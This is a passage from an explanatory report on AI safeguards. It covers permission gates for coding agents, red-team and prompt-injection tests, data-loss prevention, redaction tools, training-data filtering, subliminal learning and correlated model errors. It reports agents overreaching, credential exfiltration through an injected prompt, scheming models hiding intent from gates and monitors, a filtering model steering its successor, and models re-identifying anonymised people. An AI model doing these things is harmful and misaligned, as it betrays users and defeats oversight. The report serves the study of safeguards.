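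The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed, which suggests that a distracted person will rarely catch what the classifier misses. The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

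Anthropic paid for the study and published it to support a change to its own product. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Even so, 13.6% is so low that correcting for a moderate bias would not close the gap. The classifier's 11% miss rate is harder to apply to ordinary work because these commands were clearly dangerous, while judging the 52 overeager actions mostly depended on knowing what the user had agreed to.

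Research from outside Anthropic also found people to be poor reviewers. In an experiment by Ye and colleagues that Vaughan (2026) summarises, 107 developers worked with a coding agent that was secretly sending data out, and 94% failed to notice. When a separate monitor flagged the malicious step, 56% still accepted the code. Auto mode and Auto-review both fall back on the user after repeated blocks, which may add little if users click through warnings as they do other prompts.

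Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The grading is also circular, because a model grader could overlook the same harms as the classifier, which would make auto mode look safer than it was. Human reviewers could check for this by reading a random sample of sessions from each group.

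### Tests by outside companies

In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic failures and attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared one set of successful attacks, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. In that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

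Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had worked directly on one set, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement is general. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in normal use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists design questions that the pilot left open. One is when a monitor should step in. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent writes it will stop a lot of harmless work, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes it leaves fewer chances to catch it. Another is what counts as authorisation in a task that runs for days, when the user cannot have foreseen each step. Apollo says it wants to run similar campaigns for other AI developers, so it has some interest in showing that these campaigns work.

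Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But with all permission checks off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Nearly all of these attacks failed without auto mode, so the test could show very little about what it adds.

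The same test is more informative about OpenAI's gate. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time when it ran in Codex without restrictions and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of more than two thirds. Trajectory Labs' test did not include the safeguards in either company's browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The attackers also prepared their attacks against an older Claude model.

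A perfect score on 720 independent attempts would support a claim that at most about 0.4% of such attacks succeed. But each scenario was run ten times, and if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the limit rises to about 4%. Neither figure applies to an attacker who keeps adjusting an attack until it works. Later that month, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported on another researcher's test in which an injection got past auto mode. In a few runs, the classifier then blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful program. Willison concluded that agents at risk of attack are safe only inside a sandbox with restricted network access.

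Anthropic similarly concluded that only limits on network and file access hold against attacks that come through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt containing a harmful instruction, and Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A gate that checks whether the user wanted an action has no basis for blocking it when the instruction is in the user's own message. The hard deny on exfiltration addresses part of this problem because it applies whatever the user has asked for, but it still relies on the classifier to recognise what is being sent out.

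### An agent that is trying to get past the gate

All of this evidence concerns agents that make mistakes, overreach or are tricked into following someone else's instructions. Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch mistakes and overreach, and said in March that it did not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place.

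Both companies regard a monitor that reads the agent's private reasoning as a complement to these gates. The gate may catch a rule-breaking action even when the agent's reasoning hides its intentions, and the monitor may find a harmful purpose behind actions that all look innocent. An agent that conceals its purpose in both its reasoning and its actions could pass both checks.

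## How do data-loss prevention and AI redaction control what a model sees?

A permission gate acts after an agent has read something and decided what to do. An organisation can also step in earlier and limit what the model reads, since a model cannot repeat a card number it never received. Many of the tools for this predate language models. Data-loss prevention (DLP) means tools and rules that stop sensitive information from reaching people or systems that should not have it. A typical use is to stop an employee from e-mailing a customer list to the wrong address. Companies now apply DLP to AI assistants too.

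### From label to log

A company that wants to keep its customers' card numbers from leaking first has to classify its data, which means deciding what counts as sensitive and finding it. It can then give each document a sensitivity label, such as "public" or "confidential". People can attach these labels by hand, or software can attach them when it finds certain types of information, according to Microsoft's *Describe data loss prevention alerts*.

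Microsoft's DLP product, Purview, combines several methods to find that information. The simplest looks for keywords, and another looks for patterns, such as sixteen digits in a row. Many harmless numbers also have sixteen digits, so a validation function can check whether the last digit matches the one calculated from the others, as it must in a card number. About nine in ten random numbers fail this test. Purview also looks for supporting evidence nearby, such as an expiry date, and uses machine learning, which can help with material that has no fixed format.

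A system can also search for exact matches to known records. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) describes TiDE, a Stanford tool that removes patients' details from clinical notes and can check each note against a list of that patient's real identifiers. The list is a separate source in Zanolini's sense because it does not come from the note, but an exact search finds only the identifiers on the list.

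The company then writes a policy that specifies where to look, what counts as a match and what to do about it. In one of Microsoft's examples, a message to someone outside the company contains 95 social security numbers. The software can warn the sender, block the message unless the sender gives a reason, or block it outright. Rules often include a minimum count, so a rule with a minimum of ten card numbers lets a message with nine through.

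Purview logs the activity it monitors and can alert security staff. Microsoft advises running a new policy in simulation mode first, which records matches without acting on them. This works well for finding false blocks but poorly for finding misses, because an item that no rule recognised does not appear among the matches.

### When the reader is an AI assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions by drawing on a user's e-mails and files. It works with the user's permissions, so it cannot show them documents they could not open themselves. DLP can also block Copilot from reading documents that the user is allowed to read.

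Microsoft introduced the first such control in November 2024. It stops Copilot from using files and e-mails that carry a chosen label. A later control scans the user's prompt for sensitive information and blocks Copilot from answering if it finds any. A milder version lets Copilot answer but stops it from searching the web, so the sensitive text isn't sent to outside search engines.

These rules leave gaps, some of which Microsoft documents. The label rule applies only to labelled content, and the other two check only the text users type, so an unlabelled file full of card numbers can get past all three. DLP does not scan files uploaded with a prompt, and the label rule does not cover calendar invitations or e-mails sent before 2025. A blocked document can still appear among the answer's citations, although Copilot does not use its content. The label rule originally covered only files in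 Microsoft's own cloud storage, but Microsoft announced in *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) that, starting in mid-April, it would extend the rule to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files wherever they are stored.

A label also does little outside the software that enforces it. Microsoft (2026) told a customer that a label does not block uploads to other companies' AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. If the label also encrypts the file, the tool cannot read the contents. Otherwise, the employer needs a separate policy on the employee's device.

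### The Copilot fault of January 2026

On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising e-mails labelled confidential, despite DLP policies that should have prevented it. In advisory CW1226324, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders do not appear to have been affected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

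How serious this was depends on what the policy was for. A Microsoft spokesperson told ITPro that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). Copilot was summarising e-mails that the users had written themselves. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, nevertheless calls it a failure of policy enforcement, which seems right because customers had set up the policy to control what Copilot processed, and Copilot processed the e-mails anyway.

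Nothing in the public accounts suggests that an AI model misjudged anything. The e-mails had the correct labels, and the policy covered those labels, but ordinary code failed to apply the policy to the e-mails. This failure, which did not involve circularity, violated Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check.

A simple test would probably have caught the fault. Office365ITPros ran one after the fix, sending a message about an invented project, labelled confidential, and then asking Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The article notes that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so that folder is an obvious place to test.

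### How Privacy Filter redacts a text

The label rule withholds a whole document, whereas a redactor leaves the model most of the text. *Redakto* (2026), for example, presents software that redacts a text before the user shares it with a chatbot. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a redaction model that anyone can download and adapt. OpenAI argues that fixed rules for formats such as phone numbers miss subtler personal information, because what counts as private often depends on context.

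Privacy Filter tags eight kinds of information: private people's names, addresses, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, along with account numbers and secrets such as passwords. In OpenAI's demonstration, it masks the names and contact details in a work e-mail. It also masks a product launch date and a project file number, neither of which obviously identifies a private person.

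The model divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores each token against 33 possible labels. One label marks text to leave alone. The other 32 cover the eight categories, each of which has separate labels for the beginning, middle and end of a passage and for a passage of a single token. A decoder then chooses the best-scoring sequence of labels that makes sense as a whole. For example, it can label a token as the end of a phone number only if it labeled an earlier token as the beginning of that number.

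Privacy Filter therefore has six adjustable decoder settings instead of a single threshold like the 0.5 in *ORBIT*. These settings make it easier or harder to start a masked passage, continue it or stay in unmasked text. If a word scores slightly higher as ordinary text than as a name, the decoder normally leaves it visible. A large enough bonus for starting a masked passage makes the decoder mask the word, but it also increases false blocks, as usual.

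A redactor has to read everything it is supposed to hide. If it runs on another company's server, that company receives the text before it is redacted. Privacy Filter avoids this problem because it is small enough to run on a laptop.

### What its scores measure

On PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark for masking personally identifiable information (PII), Privacy Filter had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 94.0%. That means it missed 2% of the tokens it should have masked, and 6% of the tokens it did mask should have stayed visible. On a test of finding passwords and keys in computer code, its recall was 96.5% but its precision was only 74.7%.

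In Privacy Filter's model card, the document describing the model and its limits, OpenAI (2026) explains that many of the model's apparent mistakes on PII-Masking-300k were errors in the benchmark's labels. Its researchers used GPT-5.4 to review passages that Privacy Filter had masked but the benchmark had not labelled. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of them as genuine personal information. Human reviewers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with every one. Correcting the labels raised precision to 96.8% and barely changed recall.

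The correction was reasonable, but GPT-5.4 reviewed only what Privacy Filter had masked, so it could not find a name that both the benchmark and Privacy Filter had missed. The training is also partly circular, because a model from the GPT-5 family labelled part of the training data, and Privacy Filter may have learned to miss the same things that model misses.

OpenAI's own stress tests show how much the model relies on clues in the surrounding text. The tests used short English examples in which a phrase such as "my home landline number" appeared before the sensitive item, after it, or not at all.

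| Recall | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Phone numbers | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Addresses | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

An e-mail address is recognisable without context, but a bare string of digits could be almost anything. Recall also fell when the clue was far from the data it identified, as when a writer says early on that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later. In synthetic tests in 13 other languages, recall ranged from 80% in Hausa to 93% in Portuguese.

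According to its model card, Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, initials and unfamiliar types of password. Users can change what it treats as private only by training it further. OpenAI calls it "a redaction and data minimization aid" and says that it does not guarantee anonymity, legal compliance or safety. The company recommends testing the model on local data and keeping human review for sensitive work, such as medicine and law.

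Local testing matters because performance varies so much. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an outside evaluation on 32 datasets, reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranging from 0.86 on synthetic personal data to 0.46 on synthetic medical and legal text, with 0.60 on customer-support text. Privacy Filter still clearly beat the two older tools tested on medical and legal text. OpenAI also got poor results on the medical and legal set at first, partly because the set labels only the author's details as private. Training the model on a tenth of the set's training data raised recall from 79.5% to 96.0%.

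### Why 98% recall leaves most long documents exposed

Even one name that a redactor misses can be enough to identify someone. Suppose a document contains 50 identifiers and the redactor catches each with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. It would catch all 50 in only about 36% of such documents (0.98⁵⁰), leaving at least one identifier in nearly two thirds of them. To remove every identifier from 95% of the documents, it would need a recall of about 99.9%.

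Even 36% may be too high for Privacy Filter, because its 98% recall is measured per token, and a phone number can consist of several tokens. OpenAI's results by language appear to count whole identifiers, since their F1 scores average to the model's whole-identifier score. Recall in those results is roughly 96%, which would leave 13% of the documents clean. The 13% is probably too low, since this scoring counts a mask that is one word too long as a miss.

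Clinical notes can contain many more than 50 identifiers. In *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) defined an identifier as critical if a single miss could reveal the patient. They simulated misses in real notes, including a collection that averaged about 400 critical identifiers per document. With a miss rate of 0.1%, 27.1% of documents leaked.

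The team chose to hide the names its software missed rather than prevent the misses. The software replaces each name it finds with a realistic false one and changes the false name from time to time, so a real name left behind does not stand out. This cut the share of leaking documents to 0.1%, but only because the team stopped counting a real name as a leak unless it appeared more often than the most common false one. A reader who has other ways of recognising the real name can still find it in the text.

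### When misses cluster

Real misses are rarely independent, and the pattern of misses can raise or lower the number of clean documents without changing recall. Suppose 100 documents contain 50 identifiers each, and a redactor misses 100 of the 5,000, for a recall of 98%. If the misses are independent, about 36 documents come out clean. If the redactor misses everything in two documents because it cannot handle their script, the other 98 are clean, but those two are completely exposed. If every document mentions a hospital once by a local abbreviation that the redactor never recognises, no document is clean.

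Redaction tools often have trouble with local names. In *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)*, recall was at least 92% for names, addresses and phone numbers but only about 61% for hospitals and early learning centres, although the test included just 69 of these. Palacios and colleagues found the same weakness in general-purpose language models, which they tested on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 96% of the identifiers. Of the 211 it missed, 61 were local, mostly building names and abbreviations such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital.

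This kind of clustering is easy to fix once somebody notices it. When the researchers added the missing categories to the instructions, Sonnet's misses of local identifiers fell from 61 to 13. They had found the categories by studying errors on the same notes, so the gain might be smaller on other notes. They also tried 14 arrangements with several passes or several models, and none had a better F1 score than one pass with good instructions. The later passes had no information that the first lacked.

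The human annotators had missed many of the same local identifiers. The models masked 414 passages that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted these as false blocks. An expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all were genuine identifiers. The team then corrected the answer key for the ten notes with the largest disagreements. On those notes, Sonnet's recall with its original instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. The drop across all 100 notes would be smaller, since these ten were the worst cases, but the result shows that a redactor's score can be too high when human annotators miss the same identifiers it does.

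Scanned documents add another source of misses. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) tested Privacy Filter, Google's DLP service and 12 other set-ups on 500 images of business documents. Every set-up missed at least one critical identifier on at least 96.8% of the pages that had any, and the average number missed on those pages ranged from 5.3 to 8.7, depending on the set-up. The scoring was strict, and many of the misses were masks in slightly the wrong place, so the figures are weak evidence about redaction of plain text. But some identifiers were lost before redaction began. Amazon's text-recognition software, which half of the set-ups used, failed to read 14.6% of the critical identifiers, so the redactor never received them.

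### What remains after the names are gone

A redactor can catch every identifier on its list and still leave a person recognisable. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a redacted text that still mentions a 37-year-old female nephrologist in Brisbane. Very few people fit all four details, even though each one fits many. Privacy Filter has no tag for occupations, and OpenAI designed it to preserve context that is not strongly linked to a person.

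Language models make this kind of inference much easier. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested it with 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people. They removed direct identifiers and asked various models to name the person. The best model identified about 48% of the interviewees using web search. Wen and Li then took 143 interviews where at least one model had named the person and used Microsoft's redaction tool Presidio to mask the remaining named entities, such as organisations and places. In 85.3% of these interviews, at least one model could still name the person. Masking had changed only 0.42% of the characters, because most of the revealing details were in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role and how long a project had lasted.

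The 85.3% figure covers only interviews that a model had already solved, and everyone in the study had published details about themselves online, so it does not measure the risk to an average person. Wen and Li examined 1,250 real anonymised interviews released by Anthropic and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up under repeated checks. People with distinctive public work are more exposed. In an earlier study that Wen and Li summarise, Lermen and colleagues identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection.

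Cutting off web search removes only part of the risk. Without it, three of the models still used knowledge from training to name between 15% and 28% of the 822 interviewees. A redactor in front of a model has no control over that knowledge, which depends on the filters that select training data.

Telling the model not to identify anyone cut its average success on the 143 interviews from 75.1% to 21.6%, more than any change to the text did. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already come across it while searching. The instruction may be enough if only the final answer matters, but not if the purpose is to keep the model from learning who the person is.

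Removing more of the text works better than masking names. Wen and Li trained a small model to find the passages that other models had used to identify people. Masking those passages lowered the models' average success at identifying people to 35.1%, although Wen and Li have not yet tested this against models that played no part in the training. However, *RedacBench* (2026) found that stronger redaction often makes a text much less useful. For example, an assistant that helps a doctor with a rare case needs the patient's age, diagnosis and history, but those details may identify the patient.

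## What gets through when models filter training data for other models?

To keep a model from learning a subject, a developer has to remove it from the training data, which is far too large for people to read. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of how to do this. The researchers tried to stop language models from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. As a stand-in for that biology, they used knowledge that is close to it but fairly harmless in itself. A peer-reviewed version appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026).

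### From keyword search to classifier

The team had about 410 million web documents for the main part of training and another 89 million, richer in science, for a final phase. The first stage of the filter is a keyword search. To build the keyword list, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B processed 15,231 papers from an expert-curated collection of the unwanted knowledge and extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. Pruning left 6,178 terms. Ordinary code searches every document for these terms and keeps any document with fewer than two. About 92% of the web documents pass at this stage without being checked by a model.

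The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores long documents in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The team set a low threshold of 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the final phase. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2%. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

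In tests, the keyword list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but it includes broad terms such as "bioinformatics", and only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was unwanted. The 98% is weak evidence of how well the list works on the open web. The team drew all the test's web pages, which Llama had labelled, from pages the list had already flagged, so the list could not miss any of them. The 2% miss rate therefore comes from scientific papers and from AI-written versions of those papers as lectures, exams and articles. A web page that explained the same biology in everyday words could have passed the keyword search without counting as a miss.

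### What the filtered models knew

A better way to test the filter is to measure what a model knows after training on the filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave them multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a test written by subject experts. They dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a harder "cloze" version, in which the model never sees the options side by side. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

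| Filter | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability (four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, plus the classifier in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did no better than guessing on the cloze questions, and they lost almost no general ability. They still beat chance on multiple choice, perhaps because some of the remaining questions can also be answered by good guessing. The unfiltered model had limited knowledge too, so filtering could lower the cloze score by only about 11 points.

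Llama helped produce the keyword list and some of the classifier's training labels, but the experts' questions provide a check that doesn't depend on its judgement. However, the keyword list came from a collection of papers that includes some the experts used to write those questions. The filter and the test therefore cover the same topics, and both could miss a dangerous topic that is absent from the collection.

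### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, so the effect of filtering has to last through more training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the withheld kind of text, over 10,000 steps, and the models resisted learning it throughout. Safeguards added after a model has learned the material usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. It soon stopped working even when the further training had nothing to do with biology. The team acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not a lot, and expects the harder part for an attacker to be finding good data.

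Other work from 2026 also suggests that filtering delays learning rather than preventing it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model was about as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and the effect grew with scale. But in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a filtered model that had fallen behind on viral proteins caught up completely after training on the withheld data.

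Users can get around a filtered model's ignorance without retraining it by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract came with the question. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood further training and a supplied abstract together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model's ability to use supplied information could be useful if the model stays on its developer's servers, since the company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology. Access to that information would then depend on a check at run time again.

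Filtering has worked less well against tendencies than against facts. In two earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues discuss, removing toxic and harmful text sometimes left models easier to manipulate, even after safety training. They guess that a precise fact comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency doesn't need any particular knowledge. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a similar problem with fine-tuning data, the example responses that developers use to shape a model's behaviour. Removing the examples that showed an unwanted trait, such as negative emotion or a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test, often worked "surprisingly poorly".

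### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass from one model to another through examples that show no sign of it. Alex Cloud and colleagues first described this in 2025, calling it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in April 2026. They told a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A filter removed anything that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a student, another copy of GPT-4.1, on the remaining numbers. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

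The same thing happened when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. It also happened with a teacher that had harmful tendencies, even after the team filtered out numbers with negative associations. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that one student, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

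Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and the student start with identical weights, and a small change to the teacher's weights makes it favour owls. If the student then takes one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs on any subject, its weights will move closer to the teacher's or, at worst, stay where they are.

If *d* is the change in the teacher's weights and *s* is the student's step, the student's squared distance from the teacher changes by |*s*|² − 2*s*·*d*. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a small step therefore brings the student closer whenever it points even partly in the direction of *d*. Training on numbers produces such a step because *d* is the only reason the two models answer number prompts differently. To a first approximation, their outputs differ by *Jd*, where the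 matrix *J* describes how each output responds to each weight. Reducing the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of *JᵀJd*. The dot product of that step with *d* is a positive multiple of |*Jd*|², which cannot be negative, whatever the prompts are about.

The theorem covers one small training step, but a real student model takes many and usually learns from sampled text. It also does not apply to models with different starting weights, where the same weight change could have a different effect.

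### How alike the models have to be

Later experiments reproduced the basic result, but the size of the effect varied a lot. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* tested whether students would pick up a teacher's preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions. They did in seven of eight models, by less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the model. That now looks wrong, since *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* found the effect under full fine-tuning too, given suitable settings.

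Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did the same in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, and also varied what the teacher and student had in common. They used small open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students whose teachers had no favourite animal.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
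| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect can occur without shared starting weights, although it is much stronger and more reliable when the teacher and student come from the same model. Using a teacher from another lineage should reduce the risk for this kind of training, but some students with unrelated teachers still changed a lot. The largest gain between Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order was 61 points.

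The advantage of an unrelated teacher may disappear in another common form of training, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Tang and colleagues found no consistent difference between same-model pairs and other pairs with this method. A filter that reads the text can do little here, because the student wrote the text and the teacher influences the student only through the probabilities.

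These experiments don't show that ordinary training data is full of hidden traits. In them, a single teacher, deliberately given a strong trait, shaped all of the student's fine-tuning, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples. A collection of web pages mixes the work of millions of people and many models, with no shared trait to push the weights in one direction. The traits were also simple, as Cloud and colleagues acknowledge. A love of owls takes far less information to convey than a body of laboratory knowledge, so there is little reason to expect lists of numbers to restore the biology that O'Brien and colleagues removed. The experiments most closely resemble a developer using one model to write training data for its successor.

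### Why a better filter does not solve this

A content filter judges a document by its contents. But whether a list of numbers will pass on a trait depends on which model wrote it (the teacher) and which model will train on it (the student). The same list might give one student a preference for owls and leave another unchanged, so no filter could classify it as safe or dangerous from its content alone. Choosing a filter from an unrelated lineage is a natural remedy when a filter may share the faults of the model it checks, but it doesn't help here because transmission depends on the similarity between teacher and student.

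A developer can do more by tracking which model produced each piece of data and testing that model for unwanted traits before using its output. Cloud and colleagues similarly suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data come from, as well as how models behave. Testing only the student's behaviour could miss what it learned from its teacher. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the teachers' traits came from a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity. The students always learned the vector, even when the trait did not show up in their answers.

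Another option is to audit the data's effect on a model. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that the weight changes such data would cause correlate with the vector that steered the teacher. An auditor could look for that correlation, but would first need to know which vector to compare against. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) aims to discover hidden traits that are not specified in advance.

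Filtering can also instil a preference without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) took lists of random numbers and calculated how each number would push a model towards or away from naming, for example, the elephant as its favourite animal. When they left selected numbers out of the training signal, the model's stated favourite changed. They chose the numbers for this purpose, and the numbers that worked differed between models, so the result is not evidence that ordinary filters do this by accident. But it means that a model that controls the filter could in principle influence its successor by choosing what to remove, and an inspector who read only the remaining data would find nothing wrong.

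## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

When a gate and an agent share a lineage, the obvious remedy is to use a gate from another developer. This helps only to the extent that models from different developers make mistakes on different items. Researchers have mostly studied this with exams, because they can identify mistakes with an answer key and hundreds of models have already answered the same questions.

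### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. They did the same for 71 models and 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

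Every Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrong would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. The average pair did so 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but the average pair still matched 42% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

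Kim and colleagues then estimated how much each shared feature raised the match rate. On Hugging Face, models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

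The team also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, a task closer to gatekeeping than an exam is. The models' ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. In a simulation, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every employer had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared error explains only part of the gap.

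These models are now several generations old. The newest in the résumé test included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3.

### Correcting for chance

Two accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure of this form:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

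The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more often than that, and 1 means they always agree.

Suppose two gates each judge 1,000 actions and are right about 900 of them. If their errors were independent, both would be right about 810 actions and both wrong about 10, so the expected agreement is 82%. Suppose they actually agree on 940 actions. The similarity is then (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. They disagree on 60 actions, and each gate is wrong about 30 of those, so the other 70 of its 100 errors are shared. An increase in agreement from 82% to 94% therefore means seven times as many shared errors.

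For two equally accurate gates that give yes-or-no answers, this similarity equals the correlation between their errors, which most of the 2026 studies report. Goel and colleagues refined the measure for exam questions by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability a model assigns to each option instead of just its final choice.

### Judges favour models like themselves

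Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges had no answer key and relied on their own knowledge to decide whether each answer was correct. Each judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84.

Models that resemble a capable judge partly deserve the higher scores it gives them, because they are likely to be capable too. But even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model rated 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% of a large Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version, which has an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

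Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and to reject a right answer if it would have got the question wrong. Judges in their data therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones. This can happen even if the judge does not recognise whose answer it is reading.

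Shared mistakes may only partly explain why AI judges favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) had models choose between pairs of responses and, after correcting for measurement error, found this preference in all four families tested. It linked much of the preference to the probability the judge assigned to the text, which suggests that judges also favour familiar wording.

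### More capable models, more similar mistakes

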